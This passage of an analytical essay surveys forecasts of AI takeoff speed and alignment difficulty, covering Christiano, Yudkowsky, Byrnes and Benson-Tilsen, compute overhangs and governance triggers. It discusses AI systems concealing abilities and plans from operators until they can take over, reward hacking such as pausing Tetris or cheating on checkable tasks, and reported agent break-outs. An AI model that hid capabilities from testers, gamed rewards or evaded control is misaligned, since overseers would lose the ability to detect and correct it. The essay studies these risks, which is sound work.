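| Sudden | 3%, 3%, 3%, 3% | 113 | 100% | Fast |

The middle path illustrates an objection from *A slow takeoff might still look fast*. The AI sector begins at about a quarter of 1% of the economy and quadruples every year, while everything else grows by 3%. The AI sector grows steadily, but it is too small to affect the total much until shortly before it dominates, so the path fails the test. A slump can also make the test misleading. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who looked for historical precedents, considered the 300 years after 1300, when world output doubled although it had not doubled over the previous 1,200. He did not count this as a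 true case, because output had doubled over the 1,200 years ending in 1200 and had declined between 1100 and 1300.

Christiano uses output only to measure takeoff speed. His underlying claim is that whatever a world-ending AI can do, earlier systems could do almost as well. He argued in the chat that if an AI could improve itself to superintelligence in a day, then years earlier another AI could have done it in a month, and would have reached superintelligence first. People can usually build a worse version of a machine before a good one, and the worse version is usually worth having.

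### Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting a jump

Yudkowsky thinks economic output is the wrong thing to watch. He expects it to grow at about 5% a year until AI kills everyone within seconds. He argues that regulation would prevent AI from transforming the economy first, though an AI could seize power without permission. For example, designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves little time when approval to sell it takes much longer. Christiano replied that there was plenty of room to improve factories, solar panels, robots and chips, and that at least one country would probably allow it.

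Yudkowsky also expects a jump in ability, and his favourite example is human evolution. As Alexander summarises it, the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees and again between chimpanzees and humans. The first increase made little difference to the world, but the second produced a species that builds spaceships. Christiano answers that natural selection was not optimising for scientific ability, so it left easy improvements unmade, whereas AI companies want useful models and will make such improvements as early as they can. Yudkowsky concedes that this should change the shape of the curve of AI progress somewhat, but he still thinks the example proves that a small addition to a mind can make it far more general. Christiano's answer weakens the analogy but does not refute it, because companies can't make an improvement until they have found it.

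Yudkowsky doubts that AI developers will all be working on the right method. The Wright brothers' aeroplane and the first nuclear reactor came from unusual projects at the edge of much larger fields. DeepMind broke the trend in Go with a team of about 15 people because nobody with similar resources was trying to build the same kind of system. An AI company might likewise spend $1 billion on the decisive method before anyone else had spent $100 million on it. Christiano agrees that neglected problems can yield sudden gains, and he thinks this happened in Go when a large laboratory took over from individual programmers. But he expected the world to invest trillions of dollars in AI before it became that dangerous, which would leave few good ideas neglected.

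Their sharpest disagreement is over recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky compares it to a nuclear chain reaction, whose growth depends on how many new neutrons each neutron produces. After 10,000 rounds, a reaction that produces 0.999 new neutrons per neutron has shrunk about 22,000-fold, while one that produces 1.001 has grown about 22,000-fold. He thinks a tiny improvement in an AI's ability to do AI research could make a similar difference. Alexander found the comparison confusing because discoveries do not decay as neutrons do. In his view, any AI that can keep improving itself will eventually reach the same point, and what matters is how long each step takes.

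Christiano's estimate of the time comes from the point at which AI overtakes human researchers. It should do so when it is about as fast as they are, he argues, so AI might then take about a year to double the speed of research. The next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. The total is

12 + 6 + 3 + … = 24 months.

In practice, the time needed to run experiments and build chip factories would slow the later steps. Even so, Christiano's gradual takeoff could be over in a couple of years, with most of the acceleration in the last few months.

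### Why the dispute is hard to settle

The two views predict much the same events until shortly before the end. In the comments on the transcript, Yudkowsky described his story as business as usual followed by a sharp end, and Christiano's as smooth growth all the way. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky kept claiming events had proved him right without saying beforehand what he expected, and offered to bet on almost anything. They took another three months to find a bet, on whether AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad, which Yudkowsky thought slightly more likely than Christiano did. Alexander wrote that a win would justify only a small move towards Yudkowsky's view.

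In the chat, Christiano predicted that coding assistants would improve in small steps and make programming much faster before AI became dangerous. For Codex, OpenAI's early coding model, he guessed revenue of under $10 million a year at first, doubling annually, which would be less than $320 million after five years. Coding tools have improved through a long series of releases, but their revenue has grown much faster than he guessed. He also expected competitors to erode the high profit margins of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, but they have not. This slightly supports Yudkowsky's argument that one company can stay well ahead even when its rivals invest billions.

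Yudkowsky sometimes counted new results in Christiano's favor. In a follow-up discussion (Christiano and Yudkowsky, 2021), he called one an "iota of evidence" for Christiano. But he thought the EfficientZero result, if true, falsified Christiano's view of present-day AI. EfficientZero is a program that reportedly learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames of play.

The record since 2021 is evidence against the idea that AI advances mainly by leaps, but much weaker evidence against one leap at the end. A commenter on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* suggests that predictable improvement could continue until developers learn to generate much better training data than people have written, and that this step might be enough for AGI and lead quickly to superintelligence. The researcher Steven Byrnes expects a new paradigm, which could also break the trend.

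### Learning from weaker systems

In a gradual takeoff, researchers might catch a model deceiving its users while it was still too weak to do much harm, and then test whether their fix also worked on the next model. Such a failure could also alert people to the danger. If capabilities jumped suddenly, researchers would have to prepare a fix without having seen the problem in anything close to its final form.

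Christiano accepts more of Yudkowsky's case than this contrast suggests. His 2022 reply to *AGI Ruin* lists 19 agreements and 27 disagreements, and gives no supporting argument for most of the disagreements. He agrees that AI has a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup, and that much alignment research avoids the key difficulties. He also agrees that no current plan is likely to work without a lot of revision. Both think developers must get alignment right on the first critical try.

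He denies that they can learn nothing before then. Researchers can already build small models of alignment failure, he argues, and can study deception before it is dangerous. He also sees no need for methods to survive a single leap from low intelligence to high, since developers can keep training a system as it becomes more capable. By the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it should be able to speed up alignment research greatly too. People would still have to judge its proposals, but checking an idea is much easier than having it in almost every field. (Whether present-day iteration is working is a separate dispute, which divides the researchers who find alignment easier than expected from their critics.)

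Yudkowsky answers that an AI may hide what it can do. An AI that could conceal 95% of its plans from its operators would expect to be caught and so do nothing suspicious, while a stronger one, certain of concealing everything, could strike. The operators might credit themselves for the weaker system's good behaviour. Christiano replies that training rewards impressive results, so it would select against an AI that held back. This is a reasonable answer about hidden abilities, at least those that developers train and test, but it does not address hidden goals. An AI could do its best work and still be waiting for a chance to take over.

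Yudkowsky and Christiano are closer on whether people would respond to warnings. Yudkowsky pointed to Covid-19, a fairly predictable crisis in which governments did not take what he thought were the obvious steps. Christiano says that in 2019 he gave even odds that humanity would rise to a challenge of this kind, and that the pandemic lowered them. He adds that companies can sell useful AI without solving alignment, so commercial failure will not force them to solve it. He thinks this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but affects the scientific one much less. One reader whom Alexander quotes found a gradual takeoff potentially more frightening, because the situation would keep changing while people tried to carry out their plans, and fairly unintelligent systems might kill everyone before superintelligence arrived.

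### How much of the pessimism depends on takeoff

Christiano's probabilities are much lower than Yudkowsky's. *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023), a post by Alexander, lists estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI and gives 10 to 20% for Christiano and apparently over 90% for Yudkowsky. Christiano set out his own figures in more detail that spring, and *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* reproduces them:

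| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% |
| Most humans die because of an AI takeover | 11% |
| Most humans die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war, during or soon after the building of AI | 9% |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within 10 years of building powerful AI | 46% |

The last figure is the sum of the 22%, the 9% and a further 15% for other permanent mistakes, such as a lasting dystopia. Christiano thought half of all takeovers would leave most people alive, so he put the chance that most people would die at 20%. In an earlier interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he had put the risk at about 10% on a narrower definition, and higher if AI came soon. His more recent statements are much more alarming. In November 2026, for example, he gave a 10% chance of takeover in the following year.

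These numbers also allow a rough check on how much takeoff speed matters to him. Suppose that he held the one in three chance of a fast takeoff and the 22% chance of an AI takeover at the same time. Even if every takeover happened in a fast takeoff, the chance of takeover given a fast one would be at most

0.22 / 0.33 ≈ 67%.

Christiano would then give humanity at least a one in three chance of keeping control after the kind of takeoff that Yudkowsky expects. Yudkowsky's own estimate of the risk is over 90%, so the two must disagree about something besides speed.

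Several of Christiano's disagreements do concern other matters. MIRI compares training to natural selection, but he prefers a comparison to animal breeding, because developers can deliberately shape what they train. He thinks people bred for friendliness and obedience would probably be friendly and obedient across the present range of human behaviour, though the breeding might fail far beyond that range. He also considers MIRI's failure weak evidence that alignment is hard, since society has spent very little effort on alignment and MIRI would probably fail at most problems that established scientific fields routinely solve. He concludes that nobody knows how hard alignment is, and that people may fail at it even if it is easy.

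### What governments could wait for

Alexander concludes that people who expect a slow takeoff should put less effort into settling every technical detail in advance and more into helping governments and companies steer AI development. Such people can favour rules that take effect when tests show that a model has a particular ability. For example, a government might require outside inspection once a model can do most of an AI researcher's job, and stop further training once it can do the whole job.

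Rules of this kind work only if governments have enough time to act after a model reaches the trigger level. If a government needs six months to confirm the result and act, the rule may succeed when the model's successors take 12 months to go from that level to one that people cannot control. It will fail if they take three weeks, or if the model hides the ability during testing. Someone who expects a sudden takeoff therefore has reason to want a halt before any test gives a clear warning, and has to persuade governments when the evidence is weakest. Christiano's own doubling times also suggest setting the triggers early, because the last stages could pass faster than most governments can legislate.

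People who expect a gradual takeoff can still support a halt, because they may think that institutions will waste the warnings or that the risk is too high at any speed. Yudkowsky has also not always been more hopeful about governments than Christiano. In 2022 he was still discussing a "pivotal act", in which an AI company would use an overwhelming technical advantage to impose something like worldwide limits on powerful computers. Christiano objected that states would rightly see such a company as a threat to their existence. He thought that winning the limits through ordinary politics would be a historically unusual success, but still much more likely than Yudkowsky considered human survival to be. MIRI turned to ordinary politics in 2023.

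### Short timelines and unused chips

Some people who favor a slow takeoff think it would be safer for AGI to arrive sooner. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, considered the four combinations of short or long timelines with slow or fast takeoff. He wrote that many at OpenAI thought short timelines with a slow takeoff were the safest. He argued that a slow takeoff leaves time to solve safety problems by experiment, and that short timelines seem to make coordination easier and a slow takeoff more likely, because there is less of a "compute overhang".

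An overhang is computing power that already exists when somebody works out how to use it for much more capable AI. Suppose the first AI able to do AI research needs 10,000 chips per copy. If researchers build it when the world has a million suitable chips, they can run 100 copies at once. If they build it ten years later, when there are 100 million, they can run 10,000, and research speeds up far more abruptly.

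Hadshar and Lintz give a fuller version of this argument in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*. They think the overhang may be smaller now than it will be later, when better hardware or a rush of investment could suddenly increase the supply of compute. A moratorium on large training runs would directly enlarge the overhang. They also argue that time during takeoff is more valuable than time before it, presumably because researchers could then study the relevant systems and use their help.

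However, this exchange can leave researchers with less time overall. If AGI arrives five years earlier and takeoff lasts three years instead of one, they lose five years and gain two, so each added year of takeoff has to be worth at least two and a half ordinary years. Someone who hopes to learn from nearly dangerous models might accept that, but MIRI would not, because it thinks alignment may take generations and doubts that such models will reveal the main problems.

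Short timelines also may not reduce the overhang. Companies that reach AGI before they have spent all they can afford on chips could rapidly buy more. Short timelines may even make a slow takeoff less likely by Christiano's test, since AI would have only a few years to spread through the economy and double economic output before superintelligence arrived. *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*, an article in the newsletter *Obsolete*, calls the claim about coordination "far from obvious" and points out that Altman was himself seeking to greatly expand chip production, which would enlarge the overhang he had given as a reason to hurry.

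Companies have built AI data centres very quickly since 2023, with mixed effects on Altman's argument. They have put most of the new chips to work immediately, and the largest developers now spend so much that none of them could suddenly spend a hundred times more, which makes one possible cause of a jump less likely. But chips in use can still add to an overhang, because their owners can switch them from answering customers' questions to running AI researchers. An AI able to do research today would start with far more computing power than it would have had in 2023. Altman's reason for hurrying is therefore weaker now than when he gave it.

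The overhang remains a serious problem for a halt. If governments stopped large training runs while factories kept making chips, the takeoff after training resumed could be more abrupt than the one they had postponed. MIRI's draft treaty has this risk because it leaves the chips in existence. Limiting chip production would at least keep the stock from growing, but it would further burden everyone who uses chips for harmless purposes.

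## Steven Byrnes: a new kind of AI, and alignment unsolved

The worry about unused chips assumes that dangerous AI will need a great many of them. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, expects superintelligence to come from a kind of AI that nobody has invented yet. He guesses that a developer could train it to human level on something like one gaming graphics card. He made his case in June 2025 in two linked essays, *Foom & Doom 1*, which covers takeoff, and *Foom & Doom 2*, which covers alignment. ("Foom" is slang for a very sudden takeoff.)

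Byrnes is roughly as pessimistic as MIRI. When Liron Shapira interviewed him on *Doom Debates* in February 2026, he put his P(doom) at 90%, with caveats but without a definition or a deadline. His reasoning is unusual. He thinks language models will never become superintelligent, whereas he estimates that more than 95% of the people working on alignment, safety and AI governance think they are on a continuous path to superintelligence. He also thinks the successor to language models is probably 5 to 25 years away, and that most current efforts to delay it will achieve little.

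### The brain as evidence of a simpler algorithm

Byrnes counts an AI as AGI only if it could write a business plan, found a company and build it up to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human intervention. People do such things, so some algorithm can. In *Foom & Doom 1* he says he believes language models will never be able to do them, whatever further training they get, but he does not argue for this there.

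Byrnes argues that a better algorithm exists. The cortex, the outer layer of the human brain, consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. Byrnes regards it as more or less one uniform learning algorithm, which starts out random and learns vision, language, movement and science. The instructions for building the brain have to fit in a fairly small genome, and not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet people invented farming, computers and rockets with the same brain that had evolved on the African savannah. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that language models lack. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories of how the cortex works, but the theories contradict one another and nobody has turned one into a program that does anything impressive.

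Byrnes thinks a single AGI design could learn any job by itself, much as a person can learn to steer an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within hours. He therefore sees no need for the research projects that other researchers imagine future AIs carrying out to automate each new kind of work.

The brain proves that some physical system can do all this, but it is weaker evidence that the method is simple. One commenter suggested that the brain might depend on about 20 separate innovations, which would easily fit in the genome and which researchers might have to discover one at a time. Another quoted the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who thinks that machine learning has already uncovered many of the cortex's secrets. If he is right, researchers may already have the supposedly missing algorithm.

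One objection is that somebody would have found such a valuable algorithm by now. Byrnes concedes that very profitable breakthroughs seldom go undiscovered for years after they become possible, but he offers some exceptions, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also points to the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture that nobody has proved despite a $1 million prize, though the proof may turn out to be short. These examples show only that people can miss a simple idea for a long time. To argue that this has happened in AI, he relies on the cortex.

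### One graphics card and thirty years of work

Byrnes's figure for computing power is a guess based on what he thinks the brain computes. He expects the new kind of AI to need about 1,000 times less training computation than language models used in 2022. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the new AI would need

2 × 10²⁵ / 1,000 = 2 × 10²² FLOP.

In practice he expects researchers to use perhaps ten H100 chips and to train the AI from a random start to adult human level in a couple of weeks. Ten H100s running at half their top speed would take about six and a half weeks to perform that many operations, which is close enough for a guess this rough. However, one commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* put the computation in a human lifetime at about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which would occupy the ten chips for nearly two years and would have cost only about $200,000 in 2025. So if Byrnes is wrong by a factor of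 15, his two-week estimate is far too short, but thousands of organisations could still afford the training.

Byrnes expects a new kind of AI to attract little attention until it does something that language models cannot. He thinks that going from that first impressive result to superintelligence will take between 0 and 30 person-years of research. *AI 2027* puts the same stretch at millions of person-years. Fifteen people could do 30 person-years of work in two years, but 10,000 people would need a century to do a million, so the *AI 2027* forecast depends on AIs doing most of the research and Byrnes's does not. He guesses that the new AI will go from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence in at most about two years, and he does not rule out a single training run that goes the whole way within a week.

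His main reason is that the new AI would start from nothing. A language model gets human-level knowledge early, by learning to reproduce human text. Byrnes compares the new kind to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Getting a program to the level of a skilled human this way took a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that level took very little more. A human-level AI would also be easy to upgrade. Developers could give it more neurons, run it 100 times faster, and make a million copies that share what they learn. Developers who got stuck could look for tricks in about 100,000 papers on how the brain works.

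Byrnes explains the difference from other forecasts of fast takeoff with a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the effort that people or machines put into improving an AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. In *AI 2027*, recalcitrance is high and rising, but AIs that do research increase optimisation power even faster. Byrnes expects recalcitrance to be low once somebody finds the right algorithm, so a small team could make very fast progress with ordinary effort. Recursive self-improvement might shorten the end of an already short takeoff. He therefore expects superintelligence to arrive in a world much like today's, without the years of visible economic acceleration that Christiano predicts.

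Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely when they may be misaligned, gave the most detailed reply. Like Christiano, he expects an inefficient version to come first. He thinks that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody would use a much larger cluster to train a system that could do big parts of AI research. He also argues that simple ideas can take years to engineer. He says a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, yet developers needed many years of research to make them as capable as they are now. In chess and Go, programs took years to go from weak human play to the best. He estimates that even AlphaZero would need 30 to 300 times more computation to go from skilled to strongly superhuman play.

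Byrnes answers that a slow takeoff would need a bottleneck that lets the AI do impressive work but keeps it from superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of research, and he cannot think of one. Greenblatt suggests that the bottleneck could be efficiency, since the first version might need 1,000 times more computation than a brain, and closing that gap could take a long time. In a note added in July 2026, Byrnes argued that language models went through a long series of improvements largely because they depend on huge amounts of data and computation, and that the new kind of AI would not.

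Greenblatt's position seems stronger, since most technologies start out as poor versions of themselves. Byrnes may be right that language models are a misleading precedent, but without them he has little evidence for a number as low as 30. Greenblatt gives about a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 H100s or the equivalent will go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-funded group has built powerful AI. This scenario is narrower than Byrnes's takeoff of up to two years, so 3% is not Greenblatt's probability that Byrnes is right.

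### Why expect a successor within 25 years?

If language models fall short, short timelines lose much of their support. A commenter made this point to Byrnes, noting that neuroscientists have studied the brain for a very long time without finding its central algorithm and asking why they should find it in the next decade.

Byrnes replies that AI can advance quickly. Nobody had built a large language model before 2018, and GPT-4 came out in 2023, even though developers had to build enormous data centres and train a new workforce in between. Deep learning itself was a marginal field as recently as 2012. These examples are much better evidence of how fast a field can move once somebody has the right idea than of when somebody will have it.

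The falling price of computation is a better reason to expect AGI soon. The commenter who estimated the computation in a human lifetime expected its cost to drop from $200,000 to about $30,000 within five years, which would let many more people run experiments on that scale. But the commenter thought such reasons alone should not raise anyone's probability of AGI within ten years above about 25%. Byrnes's range of 5 to 25 years extends well beyond ten years, and he says nobody knows when the new paradigm will arrive.

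Byrnes doesn't think it matters much when AGI arrives. Even if it were 25 years away, he would consider himself more likely to die from superintelligence than from everything else combined. He also thinks alignment research has to be largely finished before the new kind of AI looks important, because so little time will remain afterwards. He doesn't expect much help from the AI itself, arguing that by the time it could contribute to alignment research, it could invent superintelligence far more easily. Language models can help before then, but he expects them to remain tools like search engines and programming software.

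### Imitation and reinforcement learning

Byrnes agrees that today's language models are fairly friendly, but he thinks people shouldn't expect the same of their successors, because those would get their abilities in a different way.

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of human-written text. When the model runs, it outputs its predictions, so it tends to write what people wrote in similar situations in its training data. Byrnes calls this imitative learning. In reinforcement learning, a system tries things, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. A system that also plans predicts the consequences of its possible actions and chooses the action with the best predicted outcome. Byrnes thinks human abilities come from reinforcement learning and planning, and that the new kind of AI's abilities will too.

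*Foom & Doom 2* illustrates the difference with a man called Ahmed queuing for ice cream. Someone with no social feelings could watch him, learn that standing there gets you ice cream, and even work out what he wants, without caring about him or about keeping one's place in the queue. Byrnes expects an AI that learns by reinforcement to see people this way, as facts about its surroundings that it can use. A language model, by contrast, copies people's behaviour directly, including their manners.

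Byrnes expects further training to preserve a language model's friendliness at first and then erode it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a model trained on human text would be sincerely kind in 60 cases out of 100, kind only until betrayal benefited it in 1, and rude or incoherent in 39. Developers then use RLHF. The raters can remove the 39 bad cases but cannot tell the 60 from the 1, so the ratio stays at 60 to 1 and about 98% of the remaining behaviour is sincere. Next, the developers train the model on maths and programming problems that a computer can check, and reward success however the model achieved it. Cheating now sometimes earns reward, so the ratio of sincere to insincere kindness falls. An AI that learned everything by reinforcement would never have had the 60 sincere cases.

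Developers could try to reward kindness, but Byrnes thinks nobody knows how to write such a reward. If a judge punishes bad behaviour whenever it sees any, an AI gets the same reward for misbehaving undetected as for behaving well. Older programs trained by reinforcement often exploited such gaps. One learned to pause Tetris forever so that it could not lose. Developers can use a flawed judge in RLHF because they let its rewards change the language model only slightly. The new kind of AI would need its reward to shape it much more strongly to learn anything useful, and Byrnes expects it to become very good at earning that reward in ways its developers did not intend.

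It would also keep learning while it worked, so an AI with good intentions in January might not have them in June. This would also make supervision harder. If an AI had spent six months planning a company, a weaker AI could not check one of its decisions without learning most of what the first AI had learned.

Byrnes agrees that humans are a counterexample, since most people are kind to their friends even though, on his account, their brains run on reinforcement learning. His research depends on this. He thinks the genome builds compassion and respect for norms into the brain's reward system, using the equivalent of a few dozen to a few hundred lines of code. If researchers worked out what those lines were, they might write something similar for an AI. This makes him less pessimistic than Yudkowsky about the technical problem. Evolution could shape human behaviour only indirectly, by selecting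 genes that produced drives, whereas Byrnes expects programmers to write an AI's drives themselves. He therefore predicts ruthless AI only if nobody makes this discovery, or something like it, in time.

In early 2026 he restated the prediction in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, which opens with an imaginary optimist complaining that he ignores the evidence from both people and language models. His account fits both kinds of evidence, and it explains why game-playing programs exploited loopholes while chatbots mostly did what people meant. But researchers have never built the kind of AI he describes, so his prediction rests mostly on theory.

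### How much of today's AI is still imitation

Companies now use much more reinforcement learning than they did a few years ago. A commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* thought this should make Byrnes less sure that language models still get most of their ability from imitation.

He offers a partly made-up example. Before any training, a model might have a 1 in 10⁵⁰ chance of producing a correct proof of some difficult theorem. After imitation it might have a 0.1% chance, after RLHF 1%, and after reinforcement learning on checkable problems 30%. One way to compare these gains is to count how many times each kind of training doubles the chance of success:

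log₂(10⁻³ / 10⁻⁵⁰) ≈ 156 doublings from imitation,

log₂(0.3 / 10⁻³) ≈ 8 doublings from everything after it.

In a follow-up from summer 2026, *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, he estimated that even if reinforcement learning took half the training computation, it might supply only 0.01% of the information a model absorbs. He added that models still write out mostly readable reasoning before answering. He takes this as a sign that imitation still dominates, because reinforcement learning gives a model little reason to keep its reasoning readable.

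One commenter objected that the amount of information is a poor measure of danger, because a model needs a lot of information to remember which pastry a bakery is known for, while a change to its goals might take very little. Byrnes agreed with most of this but added that a model also picks up goal-like habits from human text.

The objection matters because of an example that Byrnes himself uses. Suppose a problem takes 20 correct steps in a row, and reinforcement learning raises a model's chance of getting each step right from 10% to 95%. Its chance of solving the whole problem goes from

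0.1²⁰ = 10⁻²⁰ to 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%.

Byrnes is right that the model has not learned any new kind of step, but it has gone from certain failure to frequent success. A modest change in its willingness to cheat could matter just as much over a long task. Even if most of a model's ability came from imitation, it does not follow that most of its behaviour on such tasks will be friendly.

Byrnes told Shapira in February 2026 that the companies had more or less learned to limit the damage from this sort of training. The break-outs by OpenAI's agents later that year make this judgement look premature, but they fit his broader claim that rewarding results makes language models more ruthless.

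Byrnes thinks the alignment problem would remain even if language models could be turned into AGI. He argues that to invent whole new fields of knowledge, a model would have to keep changing itself over long periods, with no human text about those fields to imitate. It would have to keep whatever changes led to good results, and this would gradually erode the habits it learned from people. As he put it to Shapira, "you can choose alignment or capabilities, but not both." So if he is wrong about what language models can become, his forecasts of a cheap and sudden takeoff would lose most of their support, but he would still have a reason to be pessimistic about alignment.

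### What recent agents have changed

Shapira, a programmer, told Byrnes that he hardly looked at his own code any more. He paid $200 a month for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and said it did as much for him as a $20,000-a-month engineer. Byrnes had not tried such agents but believed the reports. He said he had never had a firm view of how far language models would get, but that if forced to guess, he would have guessed too low.

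He also withdrew his earlier prediction that language models would "plateau". He said chess engines have not plateaued either, since they keep getting better at chess. He now claims that language models will always be worse than people at building new ideas on other new ideas over months or years. A model's lasting knowledge is in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and these normally stay fixed while people use it. Anything it works out during use has to fit into its context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once.

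Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for thousands of years with no new human data. He doubts they would develop science and technology, as people did. A more practical test would be to spend a year designing a strange programming language and keep it off the internet. He guesses he would use it better than Claude Code would.

Shapira was not convinced that this limit would protect anyone, because most jobs do not require people to invent a field. He also suggested that a company could have one system take notes on an agent's work and retrain the agent every few days. Byrnes accepted that language models might take over the world without the missing ability, though he leaned towards thinking they couldn't and said he did not really know. By the summer he was confident only that they could not wipe out humanity and also advance technology by centuries and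 colonise the galaxy. He still leaned towards thinking they could not wipe out humanity even if they didn't have to survive it, but with less confidence. He gave little weight to the models' recent results in mathematics, which he said mathematicians could understand with the concepts they already had.

This claim is much more cautious than it may first appear, and harder to test. Byrnes admits in the summer post that he has trouble turning the limit into predictions about what future models will do. His surprise at the agents is a reason to trust his view of language models less, but it doesn't directly affect his argument from the brain, since a more powerful algorithm could exist even if language models reached superintelligence first. Language models might even discover that algorithm. Byrnes doubts they will do so on their own, but he says he isn't sure it would matter if they did, because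 the world would then face the same dangerous AI.

### Why he expects little from governments

Byrnes would like AGI to come later, so that there is more time for alignment research (a large *D*, in the terms used earlier), but he doubts that governments can bring this about.

Most plans for compute governance assume that there will be only a few developers, with data centres too big to hide. Byrnes expects that once researchers have published the new method, tens of thousands of people and organisations around the world will be able to train a superintelligence. He thinks that knowing where the large data centres are and what they are running would help governments only slightly. Even MIRI's draft treaty would let people keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored sites, and he expects a project to need about ten.

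Governments would have to stop the research itself. *Foom & Doom 1* says the work that matters consists largely of people testing small experimental models and posting the results online. Byrnes thinks governments are so unlikely to restrict this that discussing it is a waste of time. He recalls that the United States once tried to control the export of an algorithm, but it spread anyway and the restrictions were later found unconstitutional. The draft treaty includes a research ban, so the people who wrote it agree that the research itself would have to be stopped, but they have more hope that a ban could work.

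He also worries that campaigns for a pause could help researchers who want to replace language models with something more powerful. Most of the campaigns attack language models, and so do these researchers, who can tell campaigners that they are on the same side. Many already describe their work as making AI more "controllable", "robust" or "interpretable". Byrnes thinks they are generally sincere but mistaken, and he expects them to persuade regulators.

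Byrnes himself gives the campaigners' answer, and it is a good one. People have warned about some future, unspecified AI since Alan Turing's time, and hardly anyone listened until the warnings were about language models that they could see for themselves. Byrnes has no real reply. He still thinks it worthwhile to educate people about risks from other kinds of AI, mainly because it might bring more people into safety research. He would also like governments to make clear that companies can cooperate on safety without breaking antitrust law.

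Byrnes's criticism of compute governance depends on his view that superintelligence will come from a new kind of AI rather than from language models. If he is right, limits on large data centres would delay it only briefly and might push money and talent towards the research that worries him most. If language models can reach superintelligence, large data centres are the right thing to control, and limits on them could delay it by years. Byrnes is not certain enough to tell anyone to stop working on language models, and he says that far more people should study the risks they pose. A government that shares his uncertainty has reason to monitor data centres and to fund alignment research that does not assume the next AI will be a language model.

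Byrnes can imagine one way to slow down after somebody discovers the new method. A single group, well ahead of everyone else and able to keep its algorithms secret, could use its lead to test each step carefully. He thinks this would gain months at best, and that even if the group aligned its AI, another group would sooner or later build a misaligned one. He therefore tentatively favours having the first aligned superintelligence carry out a pivotal act like the one Yudkowsky discussed, though he considers this a bad option that may only be less bad than the others. Whoever controlled that AI would have more power than any government, and he calls such an advantage a terrifying single point of failure.

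## Tsvi Benson-Tilsen: decades may remain and may not be enough

Byrnes thinks the AI that worries him is probably no more than 25 years away. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a mathematician, expects a longer wait but is no more hopeful about alignment. He worked at MIRI for seven years and, according to Mother Jones (2026), decided that neither he nor anyone else alive was clever enough to solve the problem. In late 2024 he founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, which advocates editing the genes of human embryos. He hopes that some of the resulting people will be able to solve alignment.

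### His forecasts

In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), Benson-Tilsen defined AGI as something that would affect the world the way humanity has, by figuring out how to figure things out, learning a great deal that way, and using the knowledge to design powerful physical technology. He gave AGI a 3 to 10% chance of arriving in the next 10 to 15 years and a further 40 to 45% chance in the 45 or so years after that, with a median of about 2075. He put little trust in these figures, and wrote that he had almost no idea how much more understanding AGI would take, except that people did not seem to have it yet.

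His view seems to have changed little. In 2025 he gave less than a 4% chance that the work companies such as OpenAI were doing would lead to AGI by 2030. In April 2026 Mother Jones reported odds of "around 20 percent by 2050", without making clear whether he meant that AGI would arrive or that it would turn on people. For him the difference is small, because he expects an AGI built with present ideas to kill everyone. The figure also agrees with his older ones. Taking the middle of each range, he gave AGI a 6.5% chance by about the end of 2035 and 42.5% over the next 45 years, or about 0.94% a year if the chance was evenly spread. By the middle of 2050 that makes

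6.5% + 14.5 × 0.94% ≈ 20%.

### Ideas that come in sequence

Benson-Tilsen expects people to build AGI by combining a number of significant ideas about intelligence, some of which he thinks are still missing. Known ideas of this size include universal computation, probability distributions and gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's numbers to reduce its errors. He thinks most people never come up with such an idea, a lucky few come up with one, and only the greatest thinkers come up with several. Often one idea can't be discovered until someone has discovered another.

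Benson-Tilsen thinks money and staff help less than most forecasts assume. The researcher Carl Shulman points out that companies are increasing the computation used for AI much faster than in the past, so each year covers an unusually large part of the range of amounts that AGI might need. Benson-Tilsen accepts this logic but says it works only if companies are increasing everything AGI needs. He doesn't think they are greatly increasing the amount of deep original thought about intelligence, because many new researchers scale up or vary existing methods. Some ideas also depend on earlier ones, and adding researchers can't produce the later ideas until someone has had the earlier ones.

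He suggested modelling the wait with Erlang distributions. These describe the total length of several random waits when each begins only after the previous one ends. If *k* ideas are missing and each takes *m* years on average, the chance of having them all within *t* years is

1 − e^(−*t*/*m*) × [1 + *t*/*m* + (*t*/*m*)²/2! + … + (*t*/*m*)^(*k*−1)/(*k*−1)!].

If each idea takes ten years on average, the chance of finding all the missing ideas within ten years is 63% when one is missing, 26% when two are and 0.4% when five are. Benson-Tilsen doesn't know how many are missing, so he would mix several such distributions. To use invented numbers, if there is a 10% chance that one idea is missing and a 90% chance that five are, AGI has about a 7% chance of arriving within ten years, and the median wait is about 44 years. His 2023 forecast has roughly this shape. Nearly all of the 7% comes from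 the case where only one idea is missing, so someone who thinks that case is likely will have short timelines even if they accept the rest of the model.

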